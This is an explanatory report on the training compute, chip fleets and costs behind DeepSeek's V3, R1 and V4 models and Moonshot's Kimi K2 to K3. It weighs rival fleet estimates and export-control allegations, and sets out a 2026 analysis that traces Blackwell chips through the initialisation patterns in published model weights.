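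The $5.576 million figure was wrong as a price for R1, but the error was small if the base model is included. The figure is 19 times what DeepSeek later reported for the R1 stage alone, but only 5% below the $5.86 million for R1 and its base together. The more serious mistake was to treat the cost of a final training run as the cost of developing the model or running the company. In McKenna's article, the investor Gavin Baker corrected this mistake, noting that the figure excluded earlier research. He argued that a $6 million run could produce a model of this quality if the developer had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters. He gave no source for the hundreds of millions.

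The $294,000 training cost that DeepSeek disclosed in September came on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported the new figure alongside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. The $294,000 is the wrong number for that comparison because DeepSeek's foundation model is V3.

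### The rival claims about the fleet

The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s comes from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. He told CNBC in January 2025 that this was his "understanding", and that DeepSeek could not talk about the chips because US export controls prohibited them. He did not say how he knew. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Obviously" without adding evidence, and many people repeated the number.

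SemiAnalysis published a more careful estimate on 31 January. It believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". About 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. SemiAnalysis described at least some of the H20s as orders. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading as well as AI. They were spread over several locations. SemiAnalysis put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

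The mix matters for training because an H20's 16-bit peak is 148 trillion operations per second, 15% of an H100's. If 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s, the whole Hopper fleet had the arithmetic capacity of about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang claimed. H20s have plenty of memory and are better suited to answering users' questions than to training.

SemiAnalysis published no documents to support these numbers. In *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive* (2025), his testimony to Congress, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies attributes them to anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis did cite DeepSeek job advertisements that mentioned access to tens of thousands of GPUs, but High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, so the advertisements could be accurate even if DeepSeek had far fewer than 50,000 Hopper chips. Some of the numbers also vary between reports. A summary of the same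 SemiAnalysis article on the website OODA Loop gives server spending as $1.3 billion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported a narrower claim from SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, that DeepSeek had at least 20,000 Hopper chips, half of them H100s and half H800s.

The US government's best-known figure comes from the House Select Committee on China, which announced in April 2025 that DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips" (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). According to a news article, *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*, the committee took the number from SemiAnalysis, adding the 10,000 A100s to the 50,000 Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate covered chips that two companies owned, but the committee described them as chips used to develop DeepSeek's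 AI.

Most of those 60,000 chips could have been bought legally. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the restrictions, Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023, and H20s were still on sale there when SemiAnalysis wrote. Allen explains that only the H100s could not have reached China lawfully. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. He also cites Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. DeepSeek could therefore have obtained 10,000 smuggled H100s, but nobody has published a shipping record, invoice or photograph that ties them to the company. The House committee nevertheless stated as fact in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that DeepSeek had acquired Nvidia chips through shell companies and third-party vendors.

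Nvidia rejected the accusations. Days after Wang's interview, it said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with US export restrictions, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. When the House committee questioned its sales to Asian customers in April, Nvidia answered that the products concerned went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China. In September it confirmed that it had delivered the H800s described in the R1 paper before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Nvidia knows what it sold, but it would not necessarily know about chips smuggled to DeepSeek, and it has a strong interest in keeping its Chinese business.

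DeepSeek responded mainly in its papers, where it said it used H800s for V3 and R1 and admitted using A100s for trials. SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepSeek omitted the compute figure from its January R1 paper because the figure would have revealed a larger fleet. The 512 chips that DeepSeek eventually reported do not indicate a larger fleet, but the company is again the only source.

The House Select Committee on China later obtained documents from Nvidia, which it quotes in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (2026). According to internal Nvidia records quoted in the letter, V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. The letter also describes extensive technical help that Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek. The records may not independently confirm the GPU-hour figure, because the quoted phrases about the GPU-hours and the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" also appear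 in DeepSeek's own V3 report, and Nvidia's staff may have copied them. The letter gives no count of DeepSeek's chips.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s (Wang) | Personal "understanding", no source named |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips of several kinds (SemiAnalysis) | Unnamed industry sources and SemiAnalysis' own inference |
| Over 60,000 Nvidia chips (House Select Committee on China) | SemiAnalysis' estimate |
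| 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1 (DeepSeek) | The company's published papers, with no outside inspection |
| H800s delivered before the restrictions (Nvidia) | The seller's statement |

### How both numbers can be true

If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, the 2,048 it used to train V3 were 4% of them. Over the 57 days that V3 took, 50,000 chips could have supplied 68 million GPU-hours, and V3 needed 2.8 million. If only the 10,000 H800s were suitable and available, V3 used a fifth of them. The other chips could have been used to answer users' questions, run experiments or trade for High-Flyer, and chips in other cities would have been hard to add to the run. Many of the H20s may also have arrived after V3 was finished.

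SemiAnalysis' spending figures are also roughly consistent with V3's reported cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated at $2 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis' server and operating costs come to about $2.5 billion, or $51,000 for each of the 50,000 chips. If this covers four years of use, running 2,048 chips for 57 days costs about $4 million. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because V3 was trained on H800s, which cost more than the average chip in a fleet with many H20s.

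But V3 does not require a fleet of that size. If the final run's share of research GPU-hours was 12–23%, in line with Denain and Wu's two Chinese companies, all the research behind V3 would have taken 12 to 23 million GPU-hours. Running continuously, 1,400 to 2,700 chips could supply that in a year. Experiments leave chips idle, so the real number would be higher, but it could still be a small fraction of 50,000.

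DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips describes the cluster that trained V3, so it is compatible with DeepSeek owning a larger fleet. Only evidence about the training run could contradict that figure or the reported training time. Job logs or electricity records might show that many more than 2,048 chips worked on V3, or that the cluster ran for much longer than DeepSeek reported. Purchase records might show that DeepSeek had fewer than 2,048 H800s when V3 was in training.

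Proof that V3 was trained on H100s would show that DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s was false and that US law had probably been broken. The compute, GPU-hours and cost would stay about the same, because the two chips have the same peak rate. Allen thinks the H800 claim is well supported because much of V3's design works around slow links between chips, which a company with H100s would have had less reason to do. He adds that this does not prove that DeepSeek had only H800s.

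### Later evidence on the fleet

The best later figure comes from a transcript of a private investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which spread online in July 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports from the minutes that DeepSeek had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, Li and Wen (2026) date the meeting to May 2026 and write that institutional investors in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. In the Bloomberg report *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) are more cautious and call the comments "widely attributed" to Liang.

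If most of the 20,000 arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' figures of 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in January 2025, and it contradicts Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s if DeepSeek owned those chips and kept them. Liang may have left out chips that High-Flyer owned, and "H-series equivalent" is a vague unit, since an H20 has a fraction of an H100's speed. He also had reasons to give a low number. Smuggled H100s would be dangerous to mention, and a shortage of chips is a good argument for raising money. But misleading investors about a company's main asset is risky, and his remarks were not meant for the public.

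The lower figures deserve more weight. If DeepSeek reported its hardware honestly, it had at least the 2,048 H800s in V3's training cluster. It also shared High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, each with about a third of an H100's peak rate. Together these equal about 5,000 H100s. The chips on SemiAnalysis' full list, including the A100s, equal about 28,000 H100s. The true figure for January 2025 is probably between these two, and Liang's remarks suggest it is in the lower half of the range.

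DeepSeek can now afford many more chips. Its first round of outside funding raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, according to a translated article in the newsletter Sinocism (2026). That is more than four times what SemiAnalysis estimated the company had spent on servers by January 2025. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre under construction.

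## DeepSeek-V4 and the hardware traces in published weights

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the successor to its V3 series, on 24 April 2026. It published the weights of both sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. SemiAnalysis dates the final version of V4-Pro to 13 August. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the parameter and training token counts, so anyone can estimate the training compute. Its abstract and introduction do not mention the training chips or GPU-hours. The debate over which chips trained V4 has therefore relied on outsiders, at first US officials and journalists. In November 2026 a research group added technical evidence from the weights.

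### Parameters, tokens and compute

Both V4 models are mixtures of experts, like V3. For V4-Pro, the usual rule gives 6 × 49e9 × 33e12, or about 9.7e24 FLOP.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion | 37 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 2.5e24 FLOP | 9.7e24 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP |

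Training V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as training V3, mostly because DeepSeek used 2.2 times as much text. V4-Pro has only a third more active parameters than V3. V4-Flash took a quarter less compute than V3, but DeepSeek reports that its base model beats that of V3.2, a later model in the V3 series, on most benchmarks.

If DeepSeek had pretrained V4-Pro on its 2,048 H800s at the speed it reported for V3, the run would have lasted about 160 days and used 7.9 million GPU-hours. V4-Flash would have needed another 41 days. Leading runs usually last two to four months, so DeepSeek probably used more or faster chips for V4-Pro than for V3.

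These totals leave out post-training, which was more elaborate for V4 than for V3. DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method behind R1. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists, using answers that this model wrote itself. Each specialist needed its own reinforcement learning, which uses chips inefficiently, so post-training may have increased GPU-hours by a much larger percentage than FLOP.

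The rule also leaves out part of attention, but this is unlikely to change the estimate much because DeepSeek redesigned V4's attention to require less computation. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, despite having more active parameters.

V4 stores some of its weights in an unusually compact format. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), a report on running the smaller model on AMD chips, lists 4-bit numbers for the experts and mostly 8-bit numbers for the other weights. DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit format during post-training, rounding the weights as it trained the model so that the model could adapt to the lost precision. The format is weak evidence about the training hardware because it saves memory on any chip, and DeepSeek writes that multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers has the same peak speed on existing hardware as multiplying two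 8-bit numbers.

### Ascend support and the Blackwell allegations

After the release, a claim spread online that DeepSeek had built V4 without any Nvidia hardware. The technical report could have encouraged this belief, because it says that DeepSeek tested some of its software on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia GPUs. The software overlaps communication between experts with computation. It made ordinary use of the model 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and tasks that need quick responses, such as writing answers during reinforcement learning, up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek could therefore have used Ascend chips for part of post-training, but the tests don't show that it pretrained V4 on them, and the version of the software that it published is for Nvidia chips.

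Running a finished model is much easier than training one because it takes only the forward pass, and a single server may be enough. V4-Flash runs on a server with four AMD MI250s, and Nvidia announced that two popular software packages could run V4 on Blackwell from the day of its release. Neither fact is evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train the models.

A better clue, though still a weak one, is that DeepSeek dropped V3's limit of four servers per token, which had reduced traffic over slow links. DeepSeek calculates that a chip running V4-Pro can overlap all its communication with computation if it has one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800 at its full 8-bit speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second, more than either its NVLink (200 in each direction) or its connection to other servers (50) can carry. V4's design therefore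 seems better suited to chips with faster links. However, DeepSeek also reorganised how it divides the work among chips, and no chip computes at its peak all the time, so a run on H800s remains possible.

Allegations that DeepSeek used restricted chips are older than V4. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the technology news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of smuggled chips. Smugglers had allegedly dismantled the hardware abroad and brought it into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that the idea "seems far-fetched". US officials also alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, but neither they nor the press published technical evidence.

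### Why a model's starting weights depend on the chip

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published such evidence in the group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He worked only from weights that the developers had released, and had no leaked documents or inside sources.

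Before training begins, developers usually give each weight a random starting value. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, calculates these random-looking values from a single number, called the seed, using an algorithm called Philox. Running the same program with the same seed on the same kind of chip therefore produces exactly the same starting weights.

The same seed gives a different arrangement of numbers on a different kind of chip. A GPU divides the work of generating the numbers among many parallel threads, each of which produces its own fixed sequence. Thread 0 fills the first position in a table of weights, thread 1 fills the second, and so on. When every thread has filled one position, thread 0 continues with the next empty one. The number of threads therefore determines where each number goes.

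The number of threads depends on how many streaming multiprocessors, or processor cores, the chip has. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core when it fills a large enough table. The following table shows which thread would supply the value at position 1,000,000, counting from zero:

| Chip | Cores | Threads | Value at position 1,000,000 |
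|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | Fourth number from thread 188,992 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | Fourth number from thread 90,688 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | Fourth number from thread 66,112 |

All the chips in the last two rows are Blackwells. The GB versions combine the GPU with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor.

The method also requires some of the starting values to survive training. In the update rule that DeepSeek gives for most of V4, each training step multiplies a weight by a number slightly below one and then subtracts a correction, so the finished weight retains a shrunken remnant of its starting value, obscured by many corrections. Training leaves a few weights almost exactly as they started because, as Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* explains, developers reserve them for symbols that never occur in the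 training text.

*SeedPrints*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, supports the idea that traces of the seed last. It reports that untrained language models have small biases in their predictions that depend on the seed, and that these biases can still be detected at every stage of training. The paper uses a different method from DePue's and does not try to identify hardware.

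To find the chip, Unemployment Labs tried many combinations of seed and thread layout, generating the starting weights each would have produced and comparing them with the published weights. Only the correct pair should match well, because a wrong seed gives the wrong numbers, and the right seed with the wrong thread count puts most of the right numbers in the wrong positions. To guard against a chance match, the researchers then tested the best combination, without adjusting it, on weights they had left out of the search. They also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

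### The matches and the strength of the evidence

V4-Flash matched 148 cores and V4-Pro matched 152. Three other Chinese developers also had recent models that matched Blackwell, while their earlier models matched Hopper:

| Developer | Model | Released | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper (DeepSeek disclosed H800) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
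| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper (Moonshot disclosed H800) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper (Moonshot disclosed H800) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
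| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations, and a search that large will find some good matches by accident. The group expected the best accidental match to score about 8 sigma, or standard deviations, above the random average. This estimate is reasonable, since a random comparison exceeds 7.3 sigma about once in 6 trillion tries if the scores follow the normal distribution. The strongest results for the six Blackwell models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that the group reports reached 20 sigma.

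Such high values are possible even when each weight keeps only a faint trace of its starting value, because a model has so many weights. If the finished weights correlate at r with the proposed starting values, the result across n independent weights is about r × √n sigma. A correlation of 0.01, which would be undetectable in a small sample, gives 50 sigma across 25 million weights.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, whether a result is 49 sigma or 1,385. The remaining risk is that something other than a Blackwell chip produces the same arrangement of numbers. Unemployment Labs found one such alternative, AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts. It normally uses a different number of cores, but an operator can configure it to use 148 or 152, and the researchers confirmed that the resulting layouts match Blackwell's.

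AMD and Nvidia chips round one calculation slightly differently, and Unemployment Labs used this to tell them apart. The two results differ for 377 values in V4-Flash, where the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for those models because the developer would have had to configure an entire cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. But the case for Nvidia is somewhat weaker for V4-Pro than for V4-Flash, which also has a confirmed match on a physical chip.

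The group also tested its method on 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and the result agreed with the developer every time. For example, Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-3 Ultra names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the model's weights match 152 cores. The test set is fairly small, and a method that was wrong 10% of the time would still get all 24 right in about one attempt in twelve. The test does not support an exact error rate, but together with the statistical results and the physical checks it makes a general flaw in the method unlikely.

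Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan. This is consistent with Meituan's statement that it did not use Nvidia chips. The method also does not match every new model to Blackwell, since the newest models the group could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper.

V3's match with Hopper is consistent with DeepSeek's account but confirms only part of it. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 cores, so the weights cannot show whether DeepSeek used H800s or smuggled H100s. The weights also don't show how many chips DeepSeek used, because every chip of the same kind uses the same layout.

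### How many Blackwell chips V4 would have needed

Unemployment Labs estimated cluster sizes in the usual way, by dividing each model's training compute by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35% utilisation and by an assumed training time of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. It also assumed that each developer trained its model on the same kind of chip that created the starting weights.

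| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The figure for V4-Pro is easy to recompute. A B200 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so at 35% utilisation it performs about 7.9e14 useful operations per second. Dividing 9.7e24 FLOP by this speed gives 12.3 billion GPU-seconds, or 3.4 million GPU-hours. A 60-day run would take about 2,400 chips. Other assumptions change the number considerably:

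| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Chips for 60 days | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 million | about 4,200 | about 2,800 |
| 35% | 3.4 million | about 2,400 | about 1,600 |
| 50% | 2.4 million | about 1,700 | about 1,100 |

The best estimate of 2,000–2,500 chips thus corresponds to a training time near the two-month end of the assumed period. The outer limits of 750 and 6,000 chips are generous, since at 35% utilisation V4-Pro would take 190 days to train on 750 chips and 24 days on 6,000.

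The assumed utilisation is plausible but slightly optimistic. Nvidia's engineers ran V3's design in 8-bit on GB200s at a speed equal to about 40% of the B200's 16-bit peak, but under tidier conditions than real training. The Beam developers recorded only 21% on B300s.

For V4-Flash, the same calculation gives fewer chips than Unemployment Labs' best estimate of 1,000–1,500. At 35% utilisation, the model needs about 880,000 GPU-hours, which 650 to 870 chips could supply in six to eight weeks. Unemployment Labs' estimate implies a utilisation of about 22%, which could easily be true of a small model with many experts, where each chip has less arithmetic to do while it waits for data. Owen notes that Unemployment Labs expresses little confidence in its chip numbers, and they are best read as orders of magnitude.

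The group's calculation gives 2,000–2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This agreement shows that the formula is reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence about V3's cluster. DeepSeek's own figures imply that V3 ran at 35% utilisation for 54 days of pretraining, and anyone who enters 35% and about two months will get about 2,000 chips, whether or not DeepSeek told the truth.

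Unemployment Labs estimates the price of the largest of the five clusters at $150–200 million, and of all five at more than $500 million. It used a price of about $70,000 per chip, derived from a Wall Street Journal report that some 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, 2,000–2,500 chips for V4-Pro would cost $140–175 million. This figure is not comparable with DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3, because it is a purchase price and DeepSeek's is a rental price.

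Remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly made to investors in May 2026 imply that the company had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H-series GPUs before that spring's deliveries. It must have pretrained V4 before most of the new GPUs arrived. Because a B200 has about 2.3 times the peak 16-bit throughput of an H100, the best estimates for the two V4 clusters add up to the equivalent of 6,800 to 9,100 H100s. That total would fit within Liang's figure only if DeepSeek had few other GPUs, but it also had the H800s it used for V3. The discrepancy would disappear if DeepSeek rented some of the Blackwells and Liang did not count them, or if it used one of the smaller clusters in Unemployment Labs' range.

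### From starting weights to training, location and law

The weights preserve a trace of the chip that generated the starting values. Filling the tables with random numbers takes a tiny fraction of the work, so a developer could do this on one system and train the model on another. DeepSeek could in principle have generated the values on one rented Blackwell server and then trained V4 on Hopper or Ascend chips.

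DeepSeek could have created the starting weights on Blackwells and then trained the models on other chips, but this is not very likely. Training software normally creates the starting weights on the chips that are about to train the model, and a developer has little reason to separate the two steps. For all 24 models with known hardware, the chip identified from the starting weights was one that the developer had named. DeepSeek would also have had to separate the steps twice, because V4-Flash and V4-Pro match different Blackwell chips. DeepSeek therefore probably pretrained both models at least partly on Blackwells, though it could have used other chips for later parts of pretraining or for reinforcement learning.

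A match with Hopper is likewise weak evidence that a company has no Blackwells. The company could start training a model on Hopper chips and move the run to Blackwells, or continue training an old model on new hardware. In both cases, the weights would still have the Hopper pattern.

The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Unemployment Labs knows of no reported US licence for exporting Blackwells to China, but Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. China Money Network quotes Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital: "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." He gives the example of a customer in Shenzhen who logs in to GPUs in Johor, Malaysia. If DeepSeek trained V4 this way, it could have used thousands of Blackwells without anyone breaking the export rules.

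Smuggling would also have been feasible. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips. By Unemployment Labs' best estimates, V4's two clusters would need 3,000–4,000 chips.

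Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records its first destination, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears as an import from Taiwan only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers without AI chips, but Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the shipments must contain AI chips because the average price of a unit from Malaysia or Indonesia is $350,000–450,000. This is good evidence that restricted chips reach China in large numbers, but it does not connect any of them to DeepSeek.

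The Information's account of dismantled hardware is therefore still the only specific public claim about how DeepSeek got its chips. DePue's analysis makes it more credible that DeepSeek had access to restricted chips while developing V4, but it neither supports nor contradicts the account's smuggling claim.

### Reactions to the analysis

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the evidence strong and the presence of Blackwells in China, "whether physically or virtually", an open secret in the industry. Other coverage went further than the analysis supports. As Owen points out, TechCrunch wrote that the companies had trained the models on restricted chips, but Unemployment Labs had established only where the starting weights came from. Emergent puts the cost at $150–200 million per company, but that figure is for the largest cluster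 alone.

Most of the published criticism concerns the legal conclusions. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *黃仁勳真完了？* (2026) cites unnamed experts who caution that a hardware match does not prove that a company obtained the chips illegally. No detailed technical rebuttal, reply from DeepSeek or independent replication seems to have appeared by early December. An outside team could attempt a replication without DeepSeek's cooperation because the weights are public. A researcher who has the seed and a rented B200 can generate the starting values and compare them with the published weights, without repeating the search through 6 trillion combinations.

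Replications would be most useful for V4-Pro, for which Unemployment Labs has reported neither a physical check nor a conclusive test against AMD. The method may become less informative for future models. Now that DePue has published it, a developer can hide its hardware by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor or an older GPU, with almost no extra effort.

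## Moonshot's Kimi, from K2 to K3

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, publishes their weights but has become less open about how it trains them. It disclosed the parameter count, number of training tokens and chip type for K2, released in July 2025, but only the parameter count for K3, which was released a year later and is nearly three times as large. Outsiders can therefore calculate K2's training compute fairly precisely, but they have to guess how much training data K3 used to estimate its compute.

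### K2 and K2.5

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion total parameters, 32.6 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of pretraining compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, is 6 × 32.6e9 × 15.5e12, or about 3.0e24 FLOP, which is 8% less than for DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot largely followed DeepSeek-V3's design but raised the number of experts in each layer from 256 to 384, with each token still using eight of them.

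The token count fits the other details in the paper. Moonshot processed 67 million tokens in each training step, so 15.5 trillion tokens take about 231,000 steps, and the paper's chart of the run has an axis marked up to 200,000. Moonshot also describes a closing phase of 460 billion tokens, some of them in longer texts, which would add 3% if they came on top of the 15.5 trillion. The compute used to make synthetic data is a bigger unknown. Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of its texts in different styles but gives no compute figure for this.

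Moonshot trained K2 on H800s in servers of eight chips joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, so they were SXM modules rather than the slower plug-in cards. Its account of pretraining and infrastructure gives neither a chip count nor GPU-hours. Moonshot says its training software can run on any multiple of 32 servers (256 chips), because the number of available chips often changes. It treats 32 servers as a small setup, so the cluster was probably larger than this minimum. At 30% utilisation, K2's pretraining needs 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would take 15 months on 256 chips, almost four months on 1,024 or 58 days on 2,048. If the run lasted the usual two to four months, Moonshot used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H800s.

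In January 2026 Moonshot released K2.5, which can also process images and video. It did not start again from random weights. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company took a copy of K2 from near the end of pretraining and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, followed by 700 billion tokens of longer material. The total for K2.5 therefore includes K2's compute:

| Stage | Tokens | Compute |
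|---|---|---|
| K2 pretraining | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 FLOP |
| K2.5 training on text and images | 15 trillion | 2.9e24 FLOP |
| K2.5 training on longer material | 0.7 trillion | 1.4e23 FLOP |
| Total | 31.2 trillion | 6.1e24 FLOP |

The total is slightly too high because the copy of K2 had not quite finished pretraining. The total also leaves out the vision encoder, which turns images into tokens. Moonshot first trained it on about a trillion tokens, using a small language model with about 3 billion active parameters. By the usual rule, this training took about 2e22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the total.

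K2.5's own tokens account for half of its total training compute, which also includes the training of K2. Moonshot writes that it kept K2's training infrastructure almost unchanged, and that training with images was 90% as efficient as training on text alone. If K2's training ran at 30% utilisation, the two models together took about 6 million H800 GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

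### The $4.6 million figure

Between these two releases, Moonshot brought out K2 Thinking, a reasoning model based on K2. In November 2025, CNBC reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train, citing one unnamed source familiar with the matter, but could not verify the figure. A few days later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Moonshot's team said that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because a large part of it was research and experiments. The team did not offer another figure.

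CNBC's report did not specify whether the $4.6 million included K2's pretraining or only the extra training that turned K2 into a reasoning model. For the first possibility, the table shows how many H800 GPU-hours $4.6 million buys at different rental prices, and what utilisation Moonshot would have needed to finish K2's pretraining within those GPU-hours.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $4.6 million | Utilisation needed |
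|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 3.1 million | 28% |
| $2.00 | 2.3 million | 37% |
| $3.00 | 1.5 million | 56% |

Moonshot used 16-bit arithmetic for K2 because early tests suggested that 8-bit might make the model worse. DeepSeek's 35% chip utilization for V3 corresponds to roughly 28% in pure 16-bit training. If Moonshot used its chips about as well, it could have pretrained K2 for $4.6 million at $1.50 per chip-hour. At $2, it would have needed considerably better utilization than DeepSeek, and at $3 the $4.6 million figure is not believable. Even at $1.50, that figure leaves no money for K2 Thinking's reinforcement learning.

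The $4.6 million is more likely a rough rental price for the K2 base model, perhaps with some later training, than the cost of the reasoning stage alone, because it is very close to the likely cost of pretraining K2. It would be surprisingly large for the reasoning stage. At $2 an hour, it would buy 2.3 million GPU-hours, about 16 times the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1. That much compute is possible, since K2 Thinking can carry out hundreds of steps in a row and its answers during training were probably long. Either way, the figure covers final runs, like DeepSeek's $5.576 million, and Moonshot's remark about research and experiments suggests that its total spending was much higher.

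### What Moonshot disclosed about K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights and a 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), later that month. The model has 2.78 trillion total parameters, 104.2 billion of them active. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese analysis of the report, notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips used for the main pretraining run, the total training tokens or the GPU-hours. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* quotes details as small as the 133 milliseconds needed to save a virtual machine's state, but includes none of this information. Kimi (2026), the launch post, mentions Nvidia's H200 only as a chip on which Moonshot tested K3's ability to speed up programs.

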